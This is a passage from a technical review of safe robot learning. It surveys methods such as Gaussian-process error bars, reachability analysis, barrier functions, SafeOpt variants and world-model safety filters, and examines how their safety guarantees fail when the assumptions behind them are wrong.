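The constants differ between versions of the theorem, and Koller and colleagues have a factor of 4 where this version has √2. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) replaces the maximum γ with the information in the measurements the robot has made. This is never larger and is easy to compute, whereas computing γ exactly is NP-hard. Since β grows as data accumulate, new error bars can be wider than old ones in places. Several methods therefore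 keep only the values that lie within all the error bars so far, so that an action that has passed the safety check never fails it later.

### Mapping the safe region in advance

Infinitely many functions fit within the error bars, so a computer cannot test a plan against each of them. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues (2014), in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, treat the unknown part of the dynamics as an opponent. At every state, a Gaussian process gives a range for the disturbance, meaning the part of the motion that the known equations do not explain. The opponent may choose any value d in this range. In discrete time, the recursion for doomed states from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability becomes

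V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of min over d of V(f(s, a, d)) }.

The robot can take any action while V is positive, but when V reaches zero, it must take the action that is best against the worst disturbance. Computing V requires a grid over all states. With 100 points along each axis, the grid has a million points for a three-dimensional state and a trillion for a six-dimensional one.

Akametalu and colleagues set the range at two standard deviations on either side of the mean, which is much narrower than the theorem's error bars. To compensate, the robot measures the actual disturbance as it moves. If the measurement comes close to the limit of the range (1.8 standard deviations from the mean in their first experiment), the robot shrinks its permitted region to the states with a V at least as high as the current one. The proof then holds as long as the range contains the true disturbance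 along the border of at least one of the regions nested between the outer border and the robot, even if the range is wrong along parts of the outer border.

They tested this on a quadrotor that had to stay between 0.5 and 2.8 m above the floor while following a 60-second course that deliberately led outside these limits. In the first run, the quadrotor assumed a cautious range of disturbances and stayed within the safe region computed from it. In the second run, it used a range learned from the first, which was wrong in places. Five seconds in, it measured a disturbance near the edge of that range and shrank its safe region. It shrank the region several more times during the run and never left the permitted heights. The safe region it computed afterwards was larger than the one based on the cautious range and smaller than the one based on the mistaken range.

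In another experiment, the quadrotor started with a prior range ten times narrower than the cautious one. Without the online check, it hit the ground twice. With the check, it retreated to the state with the highest V and waited for a new model. The measured disturbance was outside the range from the start, so the proof did not apply, and the retreat was only the best available guess.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) considers robots that must return to a resting state, such as a balanced pole. The goal is to find the region of attraction, the set of states from which a given policy brings the robot back to rest. The method uses a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at rest and positive everywhere else. The robot's energy is often a good choice for v. If v decreases in one step from every state with v ≤ c except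 rest, the robot can never leave this set and eventually comes to rest. It is therefore enough to check single steps instead of predicting the robot's motion over unlimited time.

Suppose a pole's state is just its tilt, and v is the square of the tilt. A tilt passes the check if v falls even in the worst case the model predicts. From 10 degrees, the model predicts that the policy will reduce the tilt to 6 degrees, give or take 2. The worst case is 8, so 10 degrees passes. From 20 degrees, where the motor is near its limit, the model predicts 17 degrees, give or take 4. The worst case is 21, so 20 degrees fails. It passes once measurements at smaller tilts have reduced the uncertainty in that prediction to 2 degrees.

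A grid makes the number of checks finite, and a stricter condition covers the states between the grid points. If every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point, v must fall at each grid point by more than

(L_v L_f(L_π + 1) + L_v)τ,

where L_v, L_f and L_π are the largest factors by which v, the dynamics and the policy can stretch a difference. With values of 1, 1.1 and 1, this is 3.2τ. A finer grid permits a smaller decrease but takes longer to check.

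Berkenkamp and colleagues then search for the policy with the largest verified region, collect data inside it and repeat. They start from a policy that works near the resting state, which engineers can usually design because most prior models are accurate there. In their test, the method improved a neural network policy for a simulated inverted pendulum, and the pendulum never fell.

A rover exploring a map has no single resting state to return to, but it must not get stuck. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* assumes the rover's motion is known and models the unknown heights with a Gaussian process. The rover may enter a new cell only if the move is safe according to the model's error bars, it can reach the cell from known safe ones, and it can return by safe moves. The return path serves as the backup, so the rover needs no separate backup controller.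 Among the permitted cells, it visits the most uncertain one that could enlarge the safe region if the measurement there is favorable.

The test used a height map of a 120 by 70 m area of Mars, divided into cells 1 m wide. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm limited it to 25. In 525 iterations, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of a crater that it could not have left. When the algorithm did not require a way back, the rover quickly got stuck. Without the slope limit, it crossed the crater's rim and attempted an unsafe move. When it visited the most uncertain safe cells, whether or not they could enlarge the safe region, it remained safe but explored only a small part of the area.

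The test used much narrower error bars than the paper's theorem. The error bars extend √β standard deviations on each side, and the theorem sets β = 2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ) after t measurements. For γ = 10, δ = 0.05 and 525 measurements, that is more than 1,500 standard deviations. The test fixed β at 2, or 1.4 standard deviations, a value chosen for safety in each iteration separately. The result is therefore good evidence for the rules about reaching and returning, but it does not show that a rover could explore with the proven error bars.

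### Checking one plan at a time

A robot can check only the plan it is about to carry out, instead of a grid over all states. Koller and colleagues start from the measured state, compute an ellipsoid that contains every state the robot could reach in one step, and use that ellipsoid as the starting point for the next step. A plan passes if all the ellipsoids lie within the safety constraints and the last one lies inside the safe set.

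To find the next ellipsoid, they approximate the motion by a linear function around the centre of the current one. This function turns one ellipsoid into another exactly. They then add a margin for everything the approximation leaves out. If l is the largest distance from the centre to a state in the ellipsoid, the margin for each coordinate is

βσ + ½Cl² + L_g l.

The term βσ covers the model error at the centre. The second term covers the curvature of the known part of the dynamics, where C limits how fast its slope changes. The third covers how much the unknown part can vary across the ellipsoid, where L_g is the largest factor by which this part can magnify a difference between two inputs. If βσ is 1 cm, l is 5 cm, C is 1 per metre and L_g is 0.2, the three terms are 1 cm, 0.1 cm and 1 cm. The last two terms increase with the size of the ellipsoid, so a large ellipsoid adds to its own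 growth.

If the actions are fixed in advance, the ellipsoids soon become too large for any plan to pass. Koller and colleagues therefore plan with a feedback rule, which corrects each action according to how far the robot is from the centre. If one step of the dynamics multiplies deviations by 1.2 and adds an error of 1 cm, the bound after 20 steps is 1.87 m, as calculated earlier. If the feedback reduces the factor to 0.8, the bound never exceeds 5 cm. The planner must also check that the motors are strong enough to make the corrections.

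A plan made for the worst case usually does the task poorly, so the robot plans two paths that begin with the same action. One is a good path to the goal under a less strict estimate of the uncertainty, and the other leads back to the safe set under the strict estimate. The robot can take an ambitious action as long as it can return safely afterwards. Koller and colleagues tested the method in simulation on an inverted pendulum and a pole on a cart. They found that planning the return path was important for avoiding crashes and planning the other path for solving the task.

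*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses the same idea to protect a neural network policy that learns by trial and error. Before each action, a safety filter predicts what would happen if the robot took it and then switched to the backup controller. If the predicted states are likely enough to stay within the constraints and reach the safe set within N steps, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the backup controller acts. The guarantee does not depend on what the neural network has learned, because the filter checks every action the network proposes.

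The filter approximates the distribution of predicted states with a normal distribution, which is faster than drawing samples when the permitted risk is tiny. The permitted risks of the individual steps add up, so with a risk of 0.0001 per step, a run of 1,000 steps is guaranteed to be safe with a probability of at least 90%.

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on ten simulated tasks. Some violations occurred early in training, before the Gaussian process had enough data for reliable error bars, but by the end there were none on any task. A robot that has to be safe from its first action would need that data, or wider error bars, at the start.

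The filter also lowered reward on some tasks. When a cart had to move at a set speed while balancing a pole, the average return was 31 with the filter and 152 with a method that limits only the expected number of violations. That method also kept the pole up in 98% of runs. On a hopping robot with a state of 11 numbers, the safe set of the filter's simple backup controller was so small that the filter overrode the policy at every step, and the robot stood still and collected the reward for not falling. Goodall and Belardinelli had also derived the backup controller from the simulator's equations of motion, which a robot in unknown terrain would not have.

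### Collecting data without a reset

Many safe exploration methods assume that someone returns the robot to its starting point between trials, which is impossible for a rover on Mars. Prajapat and colleagues prove that a robot can learn its dynamics in one continuous run. Each plan must be safe under all plausible models (pessimism) but needs to reach an informative state under only one of them (optimism).

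The robot narrows the set of plausible models even if the optimistic model is wrong. Suppose the rover has to measure the ground 0.57 m ahead. Braking from 3 m/s, it will stop there only if the friction is 0.8, the highest plausible value. It may try if it has 1.15 m of room. If it stops there, it can take the measurement, and it has learned that the friction is 0.8. If it slides past, the extra distance shows that the friction is lower.

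The proof gives a finite limit on how many model updates the robot needs before its set of permitted policies contains essentially every policy that is safe with a margin of ε. The designers choose ε, but it cannot be smaller than a value that depends on the random disturbances. The robot cannot discover policies that are reachable only through unsafe ones. For the squared exponential kernel, the number of samples needed is close to the minimum possible for any algorithm.

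A robot that has a task does not need to learn all of this. In a second version of the method, the robot explores only as much as it needs to find a nearly optimal policy, and it must always be able to return safely but does not have to actually return. Prajapat and colleagues demonstrated this version on car racing and on a drone subject to aerodynamic effects, where the policies quickly came close to optimal without violating the constraints.

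### Where exploration has to stop

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, ask how far safe exploration can go. They call the permitted pairs of states and actions the feasible zone. A better model enlarges this zone, which lets the robot collect more data to improve the model again. Exploration ends at an equilibrium, where the robot has learned everything it can from the zone and the model justifies no further expansion.

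They prove that the zone can grow only if data from inside it rule out some possible outcomes outside it. Step 1 of the safety proof therefore needs a smoothness assumption. Yang and colleagues assume that the dynamics magnify differences by at most a factor of L. Suppose a robot considers tilts in whole degrees, its zone extends to 5 degrees, and its strongest correction reduces a tilt of 5 degrees to 4. If L is 2, the same correction at 6 degrees leads to at most 6 degrees, so 6 degrees can join the zone. If L is 3, it might lead to 7 degrees, so the robot has to stay within 5 degrees, where it has nothing left to learn.

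Their algorithm alternates between computing the largest zone under the current model and removing outcomes that contradict the data or the limit L. Removing every impossible outcome is NP-hard, so they use a quicker test that misses some. In one experiment, the state was a position and a speed, both whole numbers, and the true L was 1.73. The table gives the result for different assumed values of L, as a share of the zone that would be safe with perfect knowledge:

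| Assumed L | Rounds until exploration stopped | Share of the true zone |
|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | 1 | 0.8% |

An overestimate of 10% slowed exploration, but one of 16% stopped it almost at once. Prior knowledge had a similar threshold. The robot started with an exact model of a small area of states around its resting state, and halving the radius of that area from 2 to 1 reduced the final share from 100% to 0.4%. On a simulated pendulum, the zone reached 52% of its true size, possibly because the quicker test rules out too few outcomes. No run violated a constraint, but the experiments had no noise, and the algorithm assumed that the robot could try every permitted action in every permitted state.

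For linear dynamics, a robot can find out before any accident whether safe learning is possible. In *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems*, Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues (2023) study systems of the form x′ = Ax, where x is a list of n numbers and A is an unknown matrix. The designers know a range for A and a safety region for x. In each experiment, they start the system at a chosen x and observe the next state, x′, without noise. A starting state is safe if Ax lies in the safety region for every A that is still possible. Linear programming, a fast standard method, finds such states.

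In the simplest case, x is a single number that must stay between 1 and 3, and each step multiplies it by an unknown factor. If the factor lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the only safe starting value is exactly 2, and one step from there is enough to calculate the factor. If the factor lies between 0.5 and 2, safe learning is impossible, because any starting value below 2 could fall under 1 and any starting value above 1.5 could rise over 3.

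When the state consists of n numbers, the algorithm looks for safe starting states that are not linear combinations of those it has already tried. After n such experiments, it can calculate A exactly. If no such starting state remains and more than one matrix is still possible, it reports that safe learning is impossible. This conclusion is certain because the system is linear, so the earlier results already determine the outcome of every remaining safe experiment.

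In one of their examples, x has two coordinates that must both stay between 1 and 3. The diagonal entries of A lie between 1 and 2, and the other two lie between 0 and 1. At first, (1, 1) is the only starting point known to be safe. It leads to (1, 2), so the top row of A must be (1, 0) and the bottom two entries must add up to 2. That is enough to show that (2, 1) is also safe. Starting there leads to (2, 3), so both bottom entries are 1. A robot that had to choose all its experiments beforehand could have safely used only (1, 1), and would not have learned all of A.

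Ahmadi and colleagues also generated 100 random systems with four coordinates, and their algorithm learned each one in four experiments. The safety region was a box with every coordinate between −1 and 1, and no entry of A was larger than 4. Any start with all coordinates within 1/16 of zero is therefore safe, and without noise, even such a small motion is enough to determine its part of the matrix exactly. If the measurements are noisy but the maximum error is known, they can still compute which starting states are safe, but n experiments no longer determine the matrix exactly.

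## What happens when the assumptions behind the guarantee fail?

A safety proof is void if one of its assumptions is false, but the robot may still be unharmed. Suppose the rover's designers are sure that the friction coefficient is at least 0.4, but it is actually 0.3. From 3 m/s, the rover then needs 1.53 m to stop, while the designers allowed for 1.15 m. The rover falls if it starts braking 1.15 m from the edge, but if it starts 2 m away, it stops in time and nobody notices the mistake.

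Most of the proofs rest on four assumptions that are hard to check: the designers know an upper bound on the norm of the unknown function, the robot measures its state exactly, the dynamics don't change, and the robot starts with a safe policy.

### The norm bound

The error bars in the Gaussian process theorem extend β standard deviations on each side of the mean, and β depends on B, the designers' upper limit on the norm. With B = 2, R = 1, γ = 20, d = 4 and δ = 0.05, β is about 9.1. Many engineers use two standard deviations instead, which makes the error bars about 4.6 times too narrow for the proof.

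Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined the consequences for SafeOpt, a popular algorithm for tuning a robot's controller without trying unsafe settings. SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process to the measured performance of the settings it has tried. It tries a new setting only if the error bars and a limit on how fast performance can change between settings imply that the new setting's performance will be above a safety threshold. The Gaussian process models performance instead of dynamics, but the theorem behind the error bars is the same. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the proven β with a heuristic, often a constant of 2, 3 or 4. They count the work of Koller and colleagues among these.

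The first experiment tested how often a constant of 2 gives false error bars. It used 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy data sets from each. On average, a function went outside the error bars somewhere for 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, so large that the failures must have been concentrated on some of the functions. An engineer who tried the constant on two or three systems could easily have seen no failures.

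They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one such function, with a safety threshold slightly below the function's average value:

| Width of the error bars | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Constant of 2 | 2,862 |
| Proven formula, norm understated as 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Proven formula, true norm | 0 |

With δ set to 0.01 in the formula, the proof permits violations in 100 of the 10,000 runs. Understating the norm by a factor of four led to 13 times as many. So a false norm bound can cause accidents as well as void the proof, at least on an artificial function with one input. Researchers have reported successful experiments on real robots with constants of this size. Fiedler and colleagues grant this, but object that nobody can know beforehand which constant is large enough for a given robot, and that trial and error can't be used to find it if the robot must never fail.

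No one knows how to turn ordinary engineering knowledge into a value for B either. An engineer may know how quickly a motor responds, but the norm also depends on the kernel. If the designers choose a length scale ten times too long, a fall that required a norm of at least 2.3 requires one of at least 20. The formulas for the norm that a computer can evaluate from a finite number of points generally give only lower limits, and they need exact function values. Choosing a very large B does not solve the problem. The error bars may become so wide that no new setting passes the check, and it is hard to say what counts as very large when nobody can estimate the norm.

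### Doing without the norm bound

One reply is to take the Gaussian process out of the safety check. Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm called LoSBO, which assumes that the function changes by at most L per unit of distance and that no measurement is off by more than E. After a measurement y at the input x, a new input x′ counts as safe if

y − E − L·‖x − x′‖ ≥ h,

where h is the safety threshold. Jiang and colleagues applied the same rule to the strength of granular ground, but took their lower bound from a Gaussian process. Here the lower bound is simply y − E, the measurement minus the largest possible error. The resulting guarantee is certain instead of merely probable, and it holds whatever the Gaussian process predicts, because LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose among inputs that have already passed. Engineers can therefore adjust β to speed up learning without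 affecting safety.

In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2024) argue that control engineers can work with L because they can derive it from physics or an accurate simulation. They report that LoSBO compared very favourably with other versions of SafeOpt on artificial functions. However, there is no proof that LoSBO will explore everything it safely could, and both L and E can be wrong. Normally distributed noise has no largest value, so any E will eventually be too small. The robot can't estimate L from data before it starts, because it would have to collect those data safely. The usable range of L can be narrow. An L that is too low voids the guarantee, but in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, an L that was 16% too high stopped exploration almost at once.

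*PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) keeps the norm but estimates it from data. The norm of the Gaussian process's mean is easy to compute, but it tends to approach the true norm from below as data accumulate, so using it directly would be too optimistic. Instead, a small neural network, trained on artificial functions with known norms, predicts the true norm from this value and from how densely the robot has sampled. The algorithm then generates many random functions that fit the measurements, and accepts the prediction only if it exceeds their average norm by a margin that allows for the limited number of functions. In an example with a true norm of 1, the smallest acceptable value fell from 5.71 after 5 measurements to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

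This replaces the assumption about B with the assumption that the random functions have, on average, at least the norm of the true function. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this can be false, especially if the true norm is very large, the robot has few measurements and the designers have set too low a limit on the coefficients of the random functions. In one simulation, they deliberately set that limit too low for a function with a norm of 2. SafeOpt, with an assumed norm of 0.4, tried unsafe inputs, and PACSBO did not. But with such a low limit the check excludes very little, so PACSBO's safety came from the neural network's prediction and not from the proof. They also used PACSBO to tune two controller settings for a real pendulum on a rotating arm, without a failure in 15 trials, but one run is too little to test the stated confidence of 90%.

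*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) allows some violations instead of trying to avoid them all. The designers choose a rate α, and the algorithm guarantees that at most this fraction of its trials is unsafe, whatever the function looks like. It does this with online conformal prediction, which adjusts the error bars according to how reliable the earlier ones were. If the safety measurements are noisy, the guarantee holds only with a probability that the designers choose. The guarantee needs no smoothness assumption, because an algorithm that has reached its limit of unsafe trials can keep repeating a solution known to be safe.

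With α = 0.05, a series of 100 trials may include five failures. That rate is acceptable if a failure means spilled rice or a poor test run, but the guarantee is useless for a rover that could drive over an edge, because one fall, even in the second trial, ends the series.

### When the robot only estimates its state

The theorem about error bars allows for noise in the measured outputs but requires exact inputs. A robot that treats noisy readings as its true states learns a biased model, like the one that predicted a falling pole would right itself, and the theorem does not cover that bias. Errors in estimating the state are dangerous even if the model is perfect, because the safety filter checks whether an action is safe in a state that the robot is not in.

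Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, deal with the errors of a safety filter that acts on an estimated state. An ordinary control barrier function is a margin h that is positive inside the safe set, and the filter limits how fast it may fall. In the simplest version, the condition is

dh/dt ≥ −ah,

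where a is a positive number that the designers choose. The margin then shrinks more and more slowly as the robot approaches the border, and it never becomes negative. Suppose the rover creeps along so slowly that it can stop at once, and its action u is its speed towards the edge. If h is the distance to the edge, the condition becomes u ≤ ah. With a = 0.1 per second, the rover may approach at 20 cm/s from two metres away and at 5 cm/s from half a metre.

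Now let the estimated distance be up to 20 cm too large. When the estimate is 20 cm, the rover may already be at the edge, but the ordinary filter still allows it to drive on at 2 cm/s. The measurement-robust version prevents this in four steps:

1. The designers establish a limit ε on the distance between the estimated and the true state. It may depend on the current sensor reading.
2. They work out how much the barrier condition can change over a distance of ε. For this they need the largest slopes of three terms: L₁ for the change in h that happens without any action, L₂ for the effect of the action on h, and L₃ for ah.
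3. The filter evaluates the condition at the estimated state and requires it to hold with at least ε(L₁ + L₃ + L₂‖u‖) to spare.
4. Among the actions that pass, the filter picks the one closest to the action the policy proposed. A computer can solve this optimisation problem quickly enough to repeat it while the robot moves.

For the creeping rover, L₁ and L₂ are zero and L₃ is a, so the condition becomes u ≤ a(estimated distance − ε). The rover now stops when the estimate is 20 cm. If the effect of an action depends on the state, L₂ is positive and the required margin grows with the size of the action. The filter then restricts large actions most, because an error in the estimate changes their effect most.

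If ε is too large, no action passes the filter. Dean and colleagues turn this into a rule for collecting the training images of a camera-based estimator. They assume the estimator's error is at most cr + s/√n, where n is the number of training images taken within a distance r of the current state, c reflects how much the estimate can vary over that distance, and s reflects the noise in the training labels. Suppose cr is 0.1 and s is 0.5. If the filter can tolerate an error of 0.2 at some state, the estimator needs more than 25 images from nearby. For a tolerance of 0.15, it needs more than 100. A robot in new surroundings would have to take these images throughout the safe set, including near its border, before the filter could protect it there.

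Dean and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated Segway, using an estimator trained on 800 camera images to infer its position and tilt. With an ordinary barrier function, the Segway left the safe set. With the robust version, set for errors of up to 0.2, it stayed inside, even though the largest error in that run was 0.201, so the assumption was narrowly false and the proof did not apply. They had also estimated the slopes from neighbouring points on a grid, which can only underestimate the largest slope.

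The method assumes that the dynamics are known and that a single sensor reading is enough to determine the whole state. The second assumption excludes cases like the opaque bottle of rice.

### Learning the dynamics and estimating the state together

Three later methods, all tested only in simulation, relax different parts of this. *Safe Output-Feedback Adaptive Optimal Control of Affine Nonlinear Systems* (Ogri, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the effect of the robot's actions is known but the rest of its motion is not. An observer, a program that estimates the full state from partial measurements, contains a neural network that keeps learning during the run. The safety filter permits only actions that satisfy the barrier condition at every state within ε of the estimate. But ε depends on the region in which the robot moves, and the filter needs ε to keep the robot in that region.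 The paper avoids this circularity by proving that the controller confines the robot to some larger region whatever the value of ε, and then calculating ε for that larger region.

Two simulated systems each had two state variables, only one of which the sensors measured. The robust filter kept both systems safe, but with an ordinary barrier function, one left the safe set and the other hit an obstacle. Estimation error can therefore cause an accident if a safety filter ignores it.

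The margin was useful in the successful runs, but those runs do not test the guarantee because the margin did not meet the theorem's requirements. Ogri and colleagues acknowledge that they set ε from heuristic estimates, which can be incorrect. In the first simulation, ε was 0.7, but the initial estimate was already 0.707 away from the true state. They also assumed that the terms in the barrier condition change by at most 0.2 per unit of distance. Under the system's equations, one of these terms changes by more than 20 per unit at the starting point.

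Bae, Roh and Choi (2025), in *Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems*, go further and learn all of the dynamics, along with an observer and a function that certifies how well its estimates converge. They assume only that they know how the sensor readings depend on the state. Their bound on the estimation error is the sum of four parts. The first comes from the initial error and dies out over time. The second and third are proportional to the errors in the sensor readings and in the recorded actions, respectively. The fourth is proportional to the square root of a quantity that contains the largest error of the learned dynamics, so reducing that quantity a hundredfold shrinks this part only tenfold.

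The limit on estimation error can be loose. With the settings used for a simulated bicycle on a curved path, it allows an error of 0.5 when the sensor error is a constant 0.1. In the simulation, which had noise in both the sensor and the steering input, the typical estimation error after the first second was about 0.06.

Nobody can find the largest model error from a finite data set without another smoothness assumption, so this bound has the same problem as the norm bound. Bae and colleagues also trained the bicycle's observer on 20,000 states spread evenly over the whole region, with every quantity recorded. A robot that has to explore safely can't collect such data in advance. Bae and colleagues measured only how accurate the estimates were and did not connect the observer to a safety filter.

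Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, return to known dynamics but measure the estimation error instead of deriving it. They simulated 500 runs in which the true state was available and recorded the largest estimation error in each. For 95% coverage, conformal prediction takes the 476th smallest of these values, which was 0.074. In a new run of the same kind, the error stays within this limit at every sampling time with at least 95% probability. They enlarge the obstacles to account for this limit, add a small allowance for the time between samples, and compute the safe actions by reachability. A simulated vehicle with only noisy position measurements passed between the obstacles, and more than 95% of runs were safe.

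Coverage of 95% requires at least 19 recorded runs, and 99.9% requires at least 999. The method needs no assumption about the distribution of the errors, but the new run must come from the same process as the recorded ones. Because the safety filter influences the runs, Jahanshahi and Chen repeat the calibration until the limit stops changing.

| Method | Dynamics | Source of the error limit |
|---|---|---|
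| Dean and colleagues | Known | Assumed, or calculated from the density of training images |
| Ogri and colleagues | Effect of actions known, the rest learned | Calculated from heuristic estimates |
| Bae and colleagues | Learned | Calculated, but depends on the largest model error |
| Jahanshahi and Chen | Known | Measured in earlier runs |

### When the ground changes

An error bar that a robot calculates from old data is not guaranteed to hold when the terrain changes, because the proofs assume that one fixed function produced all the measurements. For example, five hundred calibration runs on rock don't measure the errors on ice.

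Suppose the rover has learned on rock that its friction coefficient lies between 0.55 and 0.65, so that it needs at most 0.83 m to stop from 3 m/s. It then drives onto ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, where it needs 4.59 m. Neither its plausible models nor the designers' original range of 0.4 to 0.8 included friction this low. If the rover begins to brake 0.83 m from the edge, it is still moving at 2.7 m/s when it goes over. Learning about the rock made the fall slightly worse, because with the original range the rover would have begun to brake 1.15 m from the edge and gone over at 2.6 m/s.

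New measurements may correct the model only slowly. Suppose it has 100 measurements from rock, where one braking step slows the robot by 0.59 m/s, and ten from ice, where it slows the robot by 0.10 m/s. A Gaussian process whose inputs don't distinguish the two surfaces predicts roughly the average, 0.54 m/s. Its standard deviation still shrinks as measurements are added, because it does not depend on the measured values. With measurement noise of 0.1 m/s, the standard deviation is about 0.01 m/s, so even error bars of 9.1 standard deviations end far above the true value on ice.

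Methods that keep only the values within all the error bars so far can end up with no values. If earlier measurements put the friction between 0.55 and 0.65 and measurements on ice put it between 0.09 and 0.11, no value lies in both ranges. The robot may carry out only plans that are safe under every plausible model, but if there are no plausible models, every plan meets this condition, so a program that doesn't check for this case could accept any plan. SafeOpt and LoSBO never remove an input from the safe set, so a controller setting that was safe on rock remains permitted on ice.

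Giving the model a terrain map solves part of the problem, because ice is then a different input instead of a change in the dynamics. But the robot moves very differently on either side of the border between rock and ice, so B or L must be large. A map made yesterday also doesn't show last night's frost, and no map shows tyre wear.

The most reliable fix is to include ice in the prior range. Stopping distance is proportional to v²/μ, so if the lowest plausible friction falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the rover has to halve its speed to 1.5 m/s to be sure of stopping within 1.15 m. It would have to drive that slowly near every drop. A braking test on rock would no longer be enough to justify going faster, because the rover would also need evidence that the rock continued to the edge.

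Adapting after contact, as in the method of Ward and colleagues, is less restrictive but may come too late. Detecting the change at run time has the same limitation, because a rover that is already on ice when it gets the warning may be unable to stop.

A change in the ground can invalidate the safety proof without causing an accident. If the rover drives onto a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the proof no longer holds, just as on ice, but the rover stops sooner than predicted.

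### Where the first safe policy comes from

SafeOpt, LoSBO and PACSBO all start from a set of inputs that the designers know to be safe. Zhang and colleagues need at least one such input, although they assume nothing else about the safety function. The proof for LoSBO uses the initial set as the base case of an induction, which shows that if all the inputs permitted so far are safe, then so are those that the next measurement adds. If the initial set contains an unsafe input, the base case fails, and the algorithm may try that input in its first trial. Fiedler and colleagues started SafeOpt from safe inputs in their tests, so their results do not show how often a mistake in the initial set leads to an accident.

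Designers usually take the first policy from a model that is accurate near the robot's resting state, from a simulator, or from the robot's experience elsewhere. Each source relies on assumptions about the ground that may be false in a new place. Standing still requires less knowledge. A parked rover on level ground is safe at any friction, but on ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1 it slides down any slope steeper than 5.7 degrees. A quadrotor in the air has no equivalent to parking.

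A cautious first experiment can depend on the assumption it is meant to test. The rover's earlier test stop from 1 m/s, half a metre from the edge, seemed safe only because its designers were sure that the friction coefficient was at least 0.2. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the rover needs 0.51 m to stop and would slide over the edge.

If the rover makes the same test ten metres from the edge, it will stop in time on any ground with a friction above about 0.005, so it can measure the friction without assuming a lower limit of 0.2. Chang and colleagues similarly mounted their hopping robot on a rail, so that a jump based on a false model could do no damage. On new ground, the best general approach is probably for the robot to make its first experiments where a wrong prediction is harmless. Somebody still has to find such a place, and what the rover learns there will help it at the edge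 only if the ground at the edge is the same.

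## Can a robot tell when its model is wrong?

A robot that notices an error in its dynamics model can slow down, stop or ask for help. One possible warning sign is disagreement among the predictions of an ensemble of models. The robot can measure this before it acts, but it is only indirect evidence of an error. Another is the difference between a prediction and the next observation, which is direct evidence but is available only after the robot acts. Researchers have compared the two mainly in latent safety filters, which use a latent world model to check each action.

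### Training a safety filter inside a world model

The filter of Nakamura and colleagues uses the output of the failure classifier, h(z), as its failure margin. It also needs the safety value V(z), which is negative for doomed latent states. No grid can cover a latent state of 544 numbers, so a neural network approximates V. Reinforcement learning trains this network to satisfy a modified version of the recursion for doomed states, a so-called Bellman equation:

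V(z) = (1 − γ)h(z) + γ min{ h(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }.

Here z′ is the next latent state the world model predicts, and E averages over the randomness in that prediction. Setting γ = 1 gives the original recursion, while setting it slightly below 1 makes repeated updates converge to a single solution.

Suppose an arm is lifting an open bag of sweets. Nothing has fallen out yet, so h is 0.5, but even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.4. With γ = 0.9, V is 0.05 − 0.36 = −0.31, which correctly marks the spill as unavoidable. But the equation slightly overestimates safety. If the best next value were −0.05, V would be 0.05 − 0.045 = +0.005, and the state would count as safe even though a spill was unavoidable. A γ closer to 1 reduces this error, and a filter can allow for it by requiring V to exceed a small positive threshold.

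All of this training takes place in imagined rollouts, each starting from a recorded image. In the driving task, rollouts lasted at most 25 steps, which kept the predictions close to the data. The training also produces a safe policy, which picks the action with the highest predicted value. This policy serves as a backup controller, but nobody has verified in advance that it keeps the robot safe.

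When the robot is running, the world model predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If V at that state is above the threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the safe policy chooses the action for that step.

In one simulated test, a gripper had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one recorded failure, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while h was negative only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share in which a block fell from 36% to 20%, and the gripper completed the task in all the others. With a filter that instead limits the estimated probability of failure, a block fell in 28% of trials when the limit was 0.1. Tightening the limit to 0.05 reduced this only to 22%, and the gripper left the task unfinished in 70% of trials.

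On a real arm, the filter had to keep sweets from falling out of an open bag. The arm's policy had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag. The arm spilled sweets in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four only one sweet fell out.

The same filter also worked on bags in colours absent from its training data. But M&M's come in stiffer bags, and the filter failed to prevent spills from two of the three kinds tested. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder captured the similarity between the bags, but the learned dynamics did not carry over to the new ones. The filter cannot detect this because it never compares its earlier predictions with what happened.

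### Treating disagreement as danger

A world model can also make a dangerous region look safe by wrongly predicting an escape from it. Seo and colleagues give the example of a simulated car that had to avoid two regions, one of which it had never entered in the training data. When the world model predicted a drive into that region, the car's predicted position jumped to a safe place outside it. A safety value learned from such rollouts will rate the region as safe.

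Their filter, UNISafe, uses ensemble disagreement to rule out such predictions. Let u be the disagreement about the latest predicted step, and ε the highest disagreement that counts as normal. UNISafe replaces the failure margin with

min{ h(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant. This is negative if the latent state represents a failure or if u exceeds ε. The recursion for V then also finds the states from which the robot can't avoid high disagreement, and the safe policy learns to keep away from them.

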